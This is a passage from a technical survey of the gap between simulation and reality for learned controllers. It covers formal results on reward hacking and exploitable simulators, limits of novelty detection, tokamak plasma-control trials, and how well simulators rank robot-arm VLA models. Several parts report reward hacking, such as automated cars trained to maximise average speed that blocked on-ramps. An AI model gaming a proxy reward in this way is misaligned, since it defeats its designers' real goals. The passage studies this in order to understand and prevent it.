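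The main theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that this is the general rule. It assumes finitely many states and commands, at least two commands, and that the machine can reach every state. The reward at each step may depend only on what happens in that step. The set of controllers must contain an open set, meaning that at least one controller stays in the set under every sufficiently small change to its command probabilities. Under these assumptions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the controllers identically or if one of them gives every controller the same score. A proxy that treats some unequal controllers as equal must therefore either reverse the order of some other pair or score all controllers the same.

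The expected return is a sum over states and commands, with each reward multiplied by how often the controller collects it, so it is linear in these visit counts. If two linear scores do not rise in the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls. An open set always has room for a small step in that direction. Considering only controllers with nearly the best score, or only those that choose commands with almost no randomness, does not rule this out, because both sets still contain open sets.

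The result is more favourable for a finite list of controllers, where Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the controllers lie on one straight line, because a linear score can only rise, fall or stay constant along a line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that a designer can recognize it.

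The same paper extends the main theorem to simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if one controller does better than another in simulation but worse on the real system. If the set of controllers contains an open set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all controllers exactly as the real system does or all controllers score the same. For finite sets of controllers, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

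Some reversals are too small to matter, and the paper therefore also derives a limit on their size. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in one step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

If the effective horizon is at most H, one controller cannot beat another by more than ε in simulation and lose to it by more than ε in reality. For a simulator that misplaces half a percent per step, ruling out reversals larger than 1 requires a horizon of at most 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds at 50 commands a second. A horizon of 50 steps allows reversals of about 10, and a horizon of 100 steps allows reversals of 33.1. The 100-step value matches the one in the table of Lobel and Parr's bound, and the paper derives the formula from that bound.

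The definition is so strict mainly because it treats both directions alike. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low score to some excellent behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. One way to relax the condition is to compare fewer controllers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable when only two are compared, the best controller under that proxy and a reference controller.

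Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different definition of reward hacking. They start from a base controller whose behaviour the designers already know, and count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that this controller visits. Reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base controller. In one of their examples, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. But cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely by preventing the cars behind them from joining.

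Their theorem limits the damage. If ρ is the correlation, and both gains are averages per step over the base controller, measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

χ² measures how far the new controller's situations and commands depart from those of the base controller. If the new controller keeps to half of the base controller's situations and commands and visits each twice as often, χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the square root in the bound is then 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. For these numbers, it is a true gain of 0.28.

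Neither guarantee covers a controller that enters situations the base controller never visited. The correlation carries no information about those situations, and Liu and colleagues note that the true reward in them could be arbitrarily bad. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving could not have revealed the problem. A controller can also fail while its commands stay close to the base controller's. In a simulator of diabetes patients, Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving slightly less insulin at each step can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on differences in commands alone can guarantee an improvement, so the penalty has to apply to the states the controller reaches. Designers also need to know the correlation, which they can measure only if they can judge the true result on at least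 a sample of the base controller's runs.

### Novelty and failure

Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, because a controller is often most likely to fail where it has no training. But a controller can also fail on familiar inputs and work on unfamiliar ones. The table shows what a camera-based novelty detector would do for an arm that packs boxes.

| | The arm succeeds | The arm fails |
|---|---|---|
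| Familiar image | A standard box stands in its usual place. The detector is rightly silent | A box looks standard but weighs twice as much, and it slips. The detector misses the failure |
| Novel image | The wall behind the arm has a new colour, and the arm packs as before. The detector raises a false alarm | The box is transparent, unlike any in training, and the gripper closes beside it. The detector raises a useful alarm |

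Suppose that 950 of 1,000 runs are familiar and 50 are novel, and that the arm fails in 2 percent of the familiar runs and 40 percent of the novel ones. The arm then fails in 19 familiar runs and 20 novel ones. A detector that recognized novelty perfectly would raise 50 alarms, 30 of them false, and miss 19 of the 39 failures. Conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold from recorded normal runs, can limit the rate of false alarms on further runs of the same kind, but the detector would still be detecting novelty rather than failure.

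A monitor can instead watch for signs of failure. The monitors in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* check the robot's behaviour and progress, and they don't need recorded failures to learn from. They could in principle detect the problem with the heavy box when the packing stalls, but the robot may have dropped it by then. A novelty detector can warn before the arm moves, which is a good reason to use both.

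### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detecting novel inputs is difficult because the training data contain only familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a program can learn to sort familiar inputs into known classes and flag everything else. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper. They call the task learnable if some training method, given more and more familiar data, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector of its type. The method must do this at a guaranteed rate in every case that the assumptions allow.

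Without further assumptions, detection is not learnable for any useful type of detector. The trouble comes from overlap, where the same input can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar source. The standard box and the heavy one give the same camera image. A detector that accepts this image makes no mistakes on standard boxes, and one that flags it makes none on heavy boxes. If 30 percent of the boxes are heavy, the best choice is to accept the image and be wrong 30 percent of the time. If 70 percent are heavy, the best choice is to flag it. Training on standard boxes gives no clue to the proportion. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable only if, for every share α of unfamiliar inputs,

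lowest overall error = (1 − α) · lowest error on familiar inputs + α · lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

With 30 percent heavy boxes, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.

Detection can remain unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. This happens when the detectors have limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size generally do, but can accept an unlimited number of different inputs as familiar. The proof also assumes that for each input, at least one of these detectors would flag it. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can then be arranged too intricately for any of the detectors to separate them, and the best compromise again depends on the unknown proportion. If the program only has to rank inputs by familiarity, without setting a threshold, its score no longer depends on the proportion, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results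 for ranking.

Extra assumptions can make detection learnable, for example that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and that the number of possible inputs is finite. When there is only one familiar class, the set of detectors the learner can choose from must also include almost every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. A digital camera produces a finite number of images, but there are about 10^9864 possible grey images of just 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, and no real network could represent almost every division of them.

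A more practical approach is to limit the number of familiar distributions, for instance to the few data sets that engineers have. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come close to the lowest error on the familiar data and on every permitted kind of unfamiliar data at once. The remaining error then shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of training examples. Fang and colleagues expect this to work for images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. The transparent box may well meet this condition, but the heavy box does not. More camera images would not change that, but a force sensor in the gripper would remove the overlap.

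## Trials of the same controller in simulation and on the machine

Experimenters measure the performance gap directly by running the same controller in the simulator and on the real machine. Fusion research suits this kind of trial because a run lasts only a second or two and researchers can afterwards reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements.

### Plasma control on the TCV tokamak

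A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma in place. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues reported trials of learned controllers on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Each controller reads 92 sensor measurements: 34 of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 20 of the currents in the coils. It also receives the targets for that moment, which are the plasma current, 32 points on the plasma's boundary, and the positions of any X-points, where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section is zero. It computes the coil voltages from these inputs. It never receives the plasma's actual shape, which no sensor measures directly.

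The team trained the controllers in a physics simulator, with 1,000 copies running at once. They added noise to the sensors and power supplies. Before each simulated run, they drew new values for the plasma's resistivity, its pressure and one property of its magnetic field, and kept all three fixed until the run ended. Each simulated step covered a tenth of a millisecond but took about two seconds to compute, so a full-length run took about five hours. Training took days or weeks.

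Because training is so slow, engineers would save a lot of time if a controller trained for one plasma also worked for a slightly different one. Tracey and colleagues tested this in simulation, without training the controller further. The original task was to stretch the plasma, move it, divert it and restore its shape, at a current of 150 kiloamperes (kA). Diverting a plasma means making its boundary pass through an X-point instead of touching the wall. The maximum reward is 100.

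| Change to the task | Reward | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 0.5 kA in current, 0.67 cm in shape |
| Current 10 kA higher | 94.7 | 2.8 kA |
| Current 20 kA higher | 89.9 | 5.7 kA |
| Current 50 kA lower | 76.7 | 6.3 kA |
| Plasma 2 cm lower | 97.3 | 0.78 cm |
| Plasma 10 cm lower | 84.7 | 3.4 cm |
| Plasma 20 cm lower | 33.5 | 4.9 cm |

The controller tolerated small changes well. With larger ones, the tracking errors did not reflect how much performance dropped. When the shift increased from 10 cm to 20 cm, the shape error grew by less than half, but the reward fell from 84.7 to 33.5 because the controller could no longer divert the plasma. An operator who watched only the current would see almost the same error at 20 kA above the original target as at 50 kA below it, although the reward was 13 points lower in the second case.

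Training the old controller further on the new task did not always help. For the changed currents, it reached good performance sooner than training from scratch. It also clearly helped at 2 cm, and in two of three training runs at 10 cm. At 20 cm, the old controller was a worse starting point than an untrained one. Tracey and colleagues do not know in general which changes suit this kind of reuse, but they note that a simulated test takes fewer resources than a trial on the machine.

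### A controller that was better only in simulation

The team then changed the reward to try to make the controllers more accurate. The older reward was highest for any shape error within a small tolerance, whereas the new one was highest only for a perfect shape and fell faster as the error grew. On the simple task of holding one shape steady, the new reward reduced the average simulated error from 0.567 to 0.201 cm over five training runs with each reward.

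Three controllers each held that shape on TCV for one second: an older controller, one trained with updated software and the old reward, and one trained with the new reward.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm | 1.8 |
| Updated, old reward | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm | 2.0 |
| Updated, new reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm | 4.8 |

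The new reward halved the error in simulation, but on the machine the error was 24 percent larger than with the old reward. Tracey and colleagues suspect the cause was the plasma's resistivity, which during this discharge was near the edge of the range used in training. The controller trained with the new reward may have been less robust to such values. Consistent with this, the error was small at first and grew as the effects of the higher resistivity built up in the coil currents.

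However, each controller ran for only one discharge, so either an unusual discharge or a fragile controller could explain the reversal, and the suspected cause involves both. The team would have had to repeat the discharges or run both controllers at the same resistivity to separate these explanations. If the reversal is real, TCV's simulator is exploitable in the sense defined earlier, and the new controller may have had too small a stability margin.

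A second trial used a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points close together. This time the new controller was more accurate than its predecessor on the machine as well as in simulation. It created two X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to the target distance of 6.7 cm. Then the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points. The plasma disrupted, meaning that confinement collapsed, 0.58 seconds after the learned controller took over.

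The average error in the X-point positions was 1.74 cm, against 3.66 cm for the earlier controller. This is a 52 percent reduction, although Tracey and colleagues give 59.7 percent in their text. The 1.74 cm average covers only the time before the disruption, so comparing the averages alone makes the trial look more successful than it was. The earlier controller had a small performance gap between simulation and the machine only because it was almost as inaccurate in simulation, with an error of 3.46 cm.

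In a third trial, the team sped up training by dividing a long run into three parts, which different copies of the simulator ran separately. The coil currents were reset at the start of each part, so the controller could have learned to drive the coils too hard and rely on the reset. Some copies always ran the whole simulation, which should discourage this. Training took about 10 hours instead of 40 to reach a similar reward, and the controller completed its discharge on TCV with no sign of the problem.

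### Vertical control on the EXL-50U tokamak

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller with a narrower task, controlling the plasma's vertical position on a Chinese machine. A vertically stretched plasma drifts up or down faster and faster unless a coil pushes it back. In one series of 251 EXL-50U discharges, 38 percent ended in a disruption, and 77 percent of the identified causes were vertical drifts of this kind.

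The controller reads the height Z of the plasma relative to its target and sets the voltage of one coil, between −180 and 180 volts. Its reward is the distance by which the plasma moved closer to the target in that step:

rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

Without discounting, the sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last distances, because the ones in between cancel. Discounting changes this by making early corrections worth more than late ones. The reward does not include the voltage, so it does not encourage the controller to save effort.

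For training, Xing and colleagues built a simulator from measurements of a single earlier discharge. It uses equations for the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, with coefficients updated every 10 milliseconds as the plasma changes. To check the method, they simulated the standard controller on two recorded discharges. The results matched the recordings well only after they added noise and multiplied the simulated position reading by 2.6 for the first discharge and 2.3 for the second. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in the second discharge tended to swing widely or escape control, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds. Part of the agreement therefore comes from tuning on the same discharges used for the check.

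### Adding an integral term to a learned controller

The simulated comparison modeled a different discharge from the one used in training. The target height rose by 5 cm, stayed there and returned to zero, all within 250 milliseconds. The learned controller was compared with two standard designs. One was the machine's usual PID controller, which computes its command from the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The other was an LQR, the optimal linear design introduced with the stability margins.

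Neither the LQR nor the learned controller accumulates the error. If the real machine differs slightly from the model, both can therefore settle at a constant distance from the target. Xing and colleagues added the missing quantity, the integral of the error since the start:

η(t) = ∫ (Z_target − Z) dτ

For the LQR, η was included in the design and the gains were recalculated. For the learned controller, η was added from outside, which is described as an extra input, a small correction to the voltage, or both. The table gives error as ∫ t·|Z_target − Z| dt, which weights late errors more heavily than early ones, and voltage as a root-mean-square average.

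| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Coil voltage |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Learned with integral | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

Adding the integral reduced the learned controller's error by 78 percent and raised its voltage by about a quarter. Without it, the learned controller was less accurate than the PID controller by this measure, which favours integral action because a persistent offset counts for more the longer it lasts. With the integral, the same learned controller also worked on the models of three other discharges, including the one used in training, with errors between 2.0 and 2.9 in the same units.

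Tracey and colleagues had already tried a variant of this on TCV's simulator. Their network has no memory, and they thought one with memory would be more likely to fit the simulator's quirks. Instead, they gave the network the average error in the plasma current since the start of the run as an additional input. This considerably reduced the lasting error in the current but slightly increased the shape error.

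An average is easier for a network to handle than an integral because it stays in a limited range. But unlike an integral, the average of a constant error is constant, so the command can stop changing while some error remains. Either version can hide a difference between model and machine, as integral control hid the weakening actuator in the earlier example.

### The trials on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues let the learned controller take over on just over ten real discharges, without adjusting it between discharges. It kept the plasma stable in every period while it was in control. They evaluated seven of these discharges in detail. In each, the PID controller ran from 450 to 550 milliseconds and the learned controller from 550 to 650 milliseconds. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm. The learned controller used less voltage in all seven.

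If the two controllers needed the same voltage, the learned one would show a lower voltage in all seven comparisons by chance in only one of 128 campaigns. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the order of the controllers might. The PID controller always went first, so the learned controller always took over a plasma that the PID controller had just steadied. Anything else that regularly changes between the two periods would also appear as a difference between the controllers. Swapping the order in half of the discharges would have removed this doubt.

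The scored periods also leave out the current ramp-down, the hardest part of the discharge. On one discharge, the learned controller ran until 750 milliseconds. From 650 milliseconds on, as the plasma current ramped down, the plasma drifted away from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changed plasma and the model behind the controller. The figure of 1 to 5 mm therefore describes the steady phase and is based on a total of 0.7 seconds of learned control.

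A campaign of this size cannot show that failures are rare. If the controller lost the plasma in 24 percent of its takeovers, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing eleven in a row without a loss. The trials also do not establish how much the integral term helps on the real machine, because its benefit was measured only in simulation and the paper does not make clear whether the deployed controller included it.

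### Measuring whether simulated rankings hold

Developers often use a simulator to choose between controllers. For this they don't need exact scores, as long as the better controller in simulation is also the better one in reality. Researchers on robot arms use two main measures of how well a simulator does this. Let Sᵢ be the score of controller i in simulation and Rᵢ its score on the real robot, with a bar for the average over all N controllers. The Pearson correlation is

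r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² )

It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, around 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The second measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[ (Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ) ]

The last factor is 1 if simulation and reality rank controllers i and j in a different order, and 0 otherwise. For each controller, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any controller it swapped places with, then averages these differences over all controllers. Swapping two controllers that perform almost equally in reality therefore adds little to the average.

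The two updated TCV controllers ranked in opposite orders in simulation and on the machine, where their errors differed by 0.863 − 0.698 = 0.165 cm. This is the largest violation for both, so the MMRV is 0.165 cm. The Pearson correlation is −1, as it must be for two controllers in reversed order. Adding the older TCV controller, which was clearly the worst in both settings, lowers the MMRV to 0.11 cm and raises the correlation to 0.79. This makes the simulator look fairly reliable, even though the two updated controllers are still in the wrong order in simulation.

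Both measures can also be perfect when the simulation overestimates every controller's success rate. Suppose three controllers succeed in 80, 85 and 90 percent of simulated attempts but in 20, 40 and 60 percent of real ones. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, although the simulated rates are 30 to 60 points too high.

### Correlation studies with robot arms

Recent studies apply these measures to vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built their simulator from short videos of real rooms. Software turns each video into a three-dimensional scene that can be viewed from any angle, and a standard physics program calculates how the robot and the objects move. They reproduced six real tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting scissors in a container. They describe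 four VLAs, one apparently in two versions, and ran each 20 times per task on the real arm and 50 times in simulation.

The average correlation was 0.9, and the lowest for any single task was 0.81. The team got these results after adjusting the VLAs to the simulator by mixing about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes into the original training data. Without this adjustment, the correlation was too low to rank the VLAs accurately, and too much adjustment lowered it again.

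A further experiment separated the effects of the perception gap and the dynamics gap. One VLA's performance did not drop when it received real images while its arm followed simulated movements, but it dropped by about 25 percent across three tasks with simulated images and real movements. The perception gap therefore mattered more than the dynamics gap for these tasks.

Jain and colleagues also tested two alternatives, the widely used Libero benchmark and a learned simulator. On Libero, nearly all the VLAs succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts, whether they performed well or badly on the real arm. More runs would not have helped, since each VLA had already completed 4,500. The learned simulator was a neural network that predicts the next camera images and then continues from its own predictions. It often predicted implausible events when the arm touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.22.

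*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with one real arm. Five vision-language-action models (VLAs) attempted nine tasks with changes to the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the instruction's wording, or the objects themselves. They made 11,800 runs in simulation and 1,115 on the real arm. For individual kinds of change, the correlation between simulated and real results ranged from 0.086 to 0.987. When the appearance changed, the VLA that did best on the real arm came fourth in the simulator VLA-Arena, and the VLA that did worst on the real arm came second.

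VLA-Arena and the simulator REALM were both fairly good for choosing the best VLA. π0.5 came first in both under all four kinds of change, and on the real arm under three of them. VLA-Arena was less useful for deciding what to improve, because moving the objects did the most damage there, whereas unfamiliar objects did the most on the real arm. In REALM, the four kinds of change had the same order of severity as on the real arm.

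In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested five types of controller on seven tasks, some of which required two arms or involved moving parts such as drawers. They did not adjust the controllers to the simulator, and they report the highest correlation, 0.911, with an MMRV of 0.018. The correlation for PolaRiS, also without this adjustment, was more than 0.59 lower, far below the 0.9 that Jain and colleagues had measured.

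| Simulator | Tested by | Controllers adjusted to it first? | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | Jain and colleagues | Yes | 0.9 |
| PolaRiS | Ranawaka and colleagues | No | About 0.32 or lower |
| SimFoundry | Ranawaka and colleagues | No | 0.911 |
| REALM | *A Practical Recipe* | Only for newly built tasks | 0.785 |
| REALM | *A Practical Recipe* | Yes | 0.878 |
| VLA-Arena | *A Practical Recipe* | Only for newly built tasks | 0.725 |
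| SIMPLER | *A Practical Recipe* | Only for newly built tasks | 0.402 |

The two results for PolaRiS are consistent, since Jain and colleagues had already found that it needs the adjustment. But they show that a correlation depends on the whole procedure, including the tasks, the scoring and the preparation of the controllers. For example, Jain and colleagues gave partial credit for progress, while Ranawaka and colleagues counted only completed tasks. The adjustment also changes the controller, so unless engineers deploy the adjusted version, they have tested a slightly different controller from the one they will use.

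### Small samples and selected tasks

All of these studies compute correlations across about five controllers, and that number matters more than the number of runs. With five controllers, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.99. Averaging over several tasks makes the result more reliable for these five, but gives little evidence that it would hold for a sixth, particularly since several of the VLAs are closely related.

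A ranking of five controllers can also easily be partly right by luck. REALM's average rank correlation (the Pearson correlation of the positions in the two rankings) was 0.7 before any adjustment. Of the 120 possible orders of five controllers, 14 have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order, so a random order would reach that level about 12 percent of the time in any one comparison.

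The ranking from real trials is also uncertain. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gave each VLA five real runs per task for each kind of change, or 45 runs per kind of change over the nine tasks. For a VLA that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the success rate is about 7 percentage points. For the difference between two such VLAs, it is about 10. REALM's average MMRV was only 0.03, or 3 points, so the real runs are too few to tell whether the simulator or the real trials had the order wrong. VLA-Arena's MMRV of 0.188 for changes in appearance is harder to explain by chance.

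The same doubt applies to the benefit of adjusting the VLAs. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with the real arm, while with 20 the simulator predicted the effects of the changes worse than with none. The experimenters could find the best number only because they already had the real results, which they also used to measure the improvement. A laboratory that uses a simulator to avoid real trials would have to guess the number. A fair test would apply a number chosen in advance to new tasks or new VLAs.

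The choice of tasks probably also makes the simulators look better than they would on other tasks. Jain and colleagues used only rigid objects, since soft materials and complicated contacts are still hard to simulate. They also controlled the arm through joint positions, which they found easier to simulate accurately than joint speeds. Their scores correlated at 0.98 with those of RoboArena, a large programme of real-world tests, but they warn that their simulated tasks cover only a small part of RoboArena's range. *A Practical Recipe* likewise limits its conclusions to tabletop tasks with a single type of robot. These choices are reasonable for developing a method, but they don't show how well it would work on tasks that weren't selected for it.

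A simulator that ranks existing controllers correctly may still be unsuitable for training new ones. Most of the VLAs in these studies learned from real robots and had at most a brief adjustment to the simulator, so they had little opportunity to adapt to its errors. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same paired test to check whether a reconstructed workspace is good enough to generate training data. A high correlation is useful evidence for that, but it comes from existing controllers, and training can produce behaviour that none of them showed. On TCV, the simulator correctly ranked both updated controllers above the older one, but it put the two updated controllers in the wrong order after a stricter reward had reduced the simulated error to 0.178 cm.

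## Experiments that change one condition at a time

When a controller does worse on a tokamak than in its simulator, the physics, the sensors and the power supplies all differ at once, so the drop alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Experimenters can find out by training a controller once, freezing it and running it twice from the same starting positions, first under the training conditions and then with a single factor changed. If J₀(π) is the average score in the unchanged runs and Jₖ(π) is the score after a change in factor k, the change costs

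Cₖ = J₀(π) − Jₖ(π)

In a simulator, an experimenter can turn a camera by exactly ten degrees and leave everything else alone. The experimenter also needs runs with the camera in its original position, because a 60 percent success rate after the turn is a drop of 35 percentage points if the controller succeeded in 95 percent of attempts before, but no drop if it succeeded in only 60 percent. Using the same starting positions and random numbers in both sets of runs keeps an easy or difficult start from being mistaken for an effect of the turn.

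### Five kinds of shift in a grid world

Wibowo and colleagues tested all five of their places of shift in a small simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles. A program has to reach a target but observes only the cells near it. They trained it with three standard algorithms. DQN estimates the return of each command and chooses the command with the highest estimate. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of the commands directly, and PPO also limits the size of each adjustment. After 250 attempts, they changed one factor and the program continued for another 150. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

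| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Observation: the view is displaced by one cell in both directions | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Starting state: the program starts on the right side instead of at the bottom | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| Dynamics: the obstacles move one cell per step | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Reward: smaller penalty for collisions, smaller prize, larger cost per move | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
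| Policy implementation: the program chooses commands from rounded values | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

Performance fell most for DQN and A2C when the view was displaced, and for PPO when the obstacles began to move. PPO's success rate rose under two of the changes, but only because it was still learning. For all three algorithms, every changed run did worse on average than the run without a change, so comparing with the earlier success rate understates the effect of a change. The averages for whole runs imply that DQN would have reached about 99.5 percent without a change, so the rounding lowered its success rate by about 13 points instead of the 9 that the table suggests. Results also varied a lot between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues caution that several differences between the algorithms are small by comparison.

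Because the programs kept learning after the change, the experiment mostly measures how well they adapt. The new reward had an effect only because they were still learning. The study measures the immediate impact separately, but it does so by comparing averages over the last 50 attempts, so a single attempt can change the result by at most 2 points. For DQN with the new starting side, the measure fell by exactly 2 points on average, which is possible only if the program failed its first attempt after the change in all five runs.

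Wibowo and colleagues cite results from another benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, in which controllers were tested without further learning. A simulated two-legged runner trained with PPO scored 5,751 under its training conditions. Random noise in its sensor readings reduced this to 901, and noise of the same nominal size in its commands reduced it to 3,790. The same nominal size does not mean the two disturbances were equally severe, because sensor readings and commands are different quantities.

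Which controller is more robust can depend on which condition changes. In tests with a simulated robot hand, two training methods called PIE-G and SGQN started with similar success rates, 86 and 89 percent. When colours changed strongly, PIE-G lost 30 percent of its performance and SGQN lost 64 percent. When the camera view changed strongly, PIE-G lost 81 percent and SGQN lost 43 percent. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the starting values off published graphs.

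### Robot arms that repeat what they practised

Libero is a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. In the PolaRiS study, good and bad VLAs scored almost alike on it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that Libero scores are so high because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where the objects stand. A VLA can therefore pass by merely memorizing the movements.

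In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied seven kinds of change to the same tasks and tested ten VLAs, some of them variants of one another. The first column of numbers below gives the average result across all ten.

| Change | Average drop in success (points) | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or angle of the external camera | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 45 | 88 |
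| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Extra objects, or a displaced target | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Textures of the background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

π0, for example, succeeded in 94.2 percent of the standard tests, but in only 15.8 percent with a moved camera and 6.6 percent with a different starting pose. The VLA that coped best with a new starting pose, UniVLA, was also the one that lost most when the camera moved, so a single robustness score would hide its main weakness.

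Part of the difference between the VLAs comes from their cameras. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera on the arm's wrist, succeeded in 59.7 percent of attempts after the external camera moved, compared with 16.8 percent for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view of an object stays much the same. Fei and colleagues checked this by blacking out the external camera, and VLAs with a wrist camera still completed between 43 and 67 percent of their tasks. When both cameras were blacked out, success fell to almost zero.

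Rewording the instruction reduced success comparatively little. To test whether this reflected a good command of language, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the tasks that vary the object, and lost a lot only on the long tasks with several steps. They then changed the goal within the same scene, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object.

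The researchers conclude that these VLAs rely on fixed links between visual input and movement. The evidence is strong where the scene alone reveals the task, because a VLA can then learn the task without using the instruction. The words can still matter, though. Rewording the instruction lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 50 points, and performance on the long tasks fell when the instruction was missing.

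Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. The models' success rates fell from over 90 percent to nearly zero when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. For OpenVLA and π0, success collapsed once an object was more than 0.2 simulator length units from its usual position. π0.5 tolerated about 0.4 units and succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks where the other two scored 0 percent. The often-quoted fall to 0 percent therefore does not apply to every VLA or every kind of change.

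Individual runs show more clearly what went wrong. The arm had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When a tin of alphabet soup stood in the bottle's place, the arm grasped the soup. When nothing stood there, it closed its gripper on empty air. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". These are examples without counts, but they matter for silent failure because the arm's path was almost the same each time. A monitor that compared the arm's movements with those of normal runs would not have flagged the run with the soup.

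Memorized movement explains at least some of these failures better than goal misgeneralization does, even though the arm still grasps competently and takes the wrong thing, as it would if it had learned the wrong goal. If the arm had learned to pursue whatever object was in the scene, it should have followed the object to its new position, but it reached for the old position. One VLA had also learned to put a bowl on a stove and to turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both.

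### Newer VLAs and graded disturbances

VLAs have since improved. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on the standard Libero tasks, where it succeeded in 96.75 percent of 2,000 attempts. Without further training, it succeeded in 80.03 percent of the 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. Its average success rate across the seven kinds of change, weighted equally, was 81 percent, compared with 73 percent for the best of the ten earlier VLAs.

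Changes to the camera view and starting pose are still the weak points. ABot-M0 succeeded in about 95 percent of attempts with altered lighting, but in 65.7 percent with a changed camera view and 60.8 percent with a new starting pose. π0-fast, an earlier VLA, had already reached 66.4 percent with a changed camera view. Ma and colleagues ran each altered task only once, which is enough for an overall average but does not show whether ABot-M0 would reliably repeat a success on a particular task.

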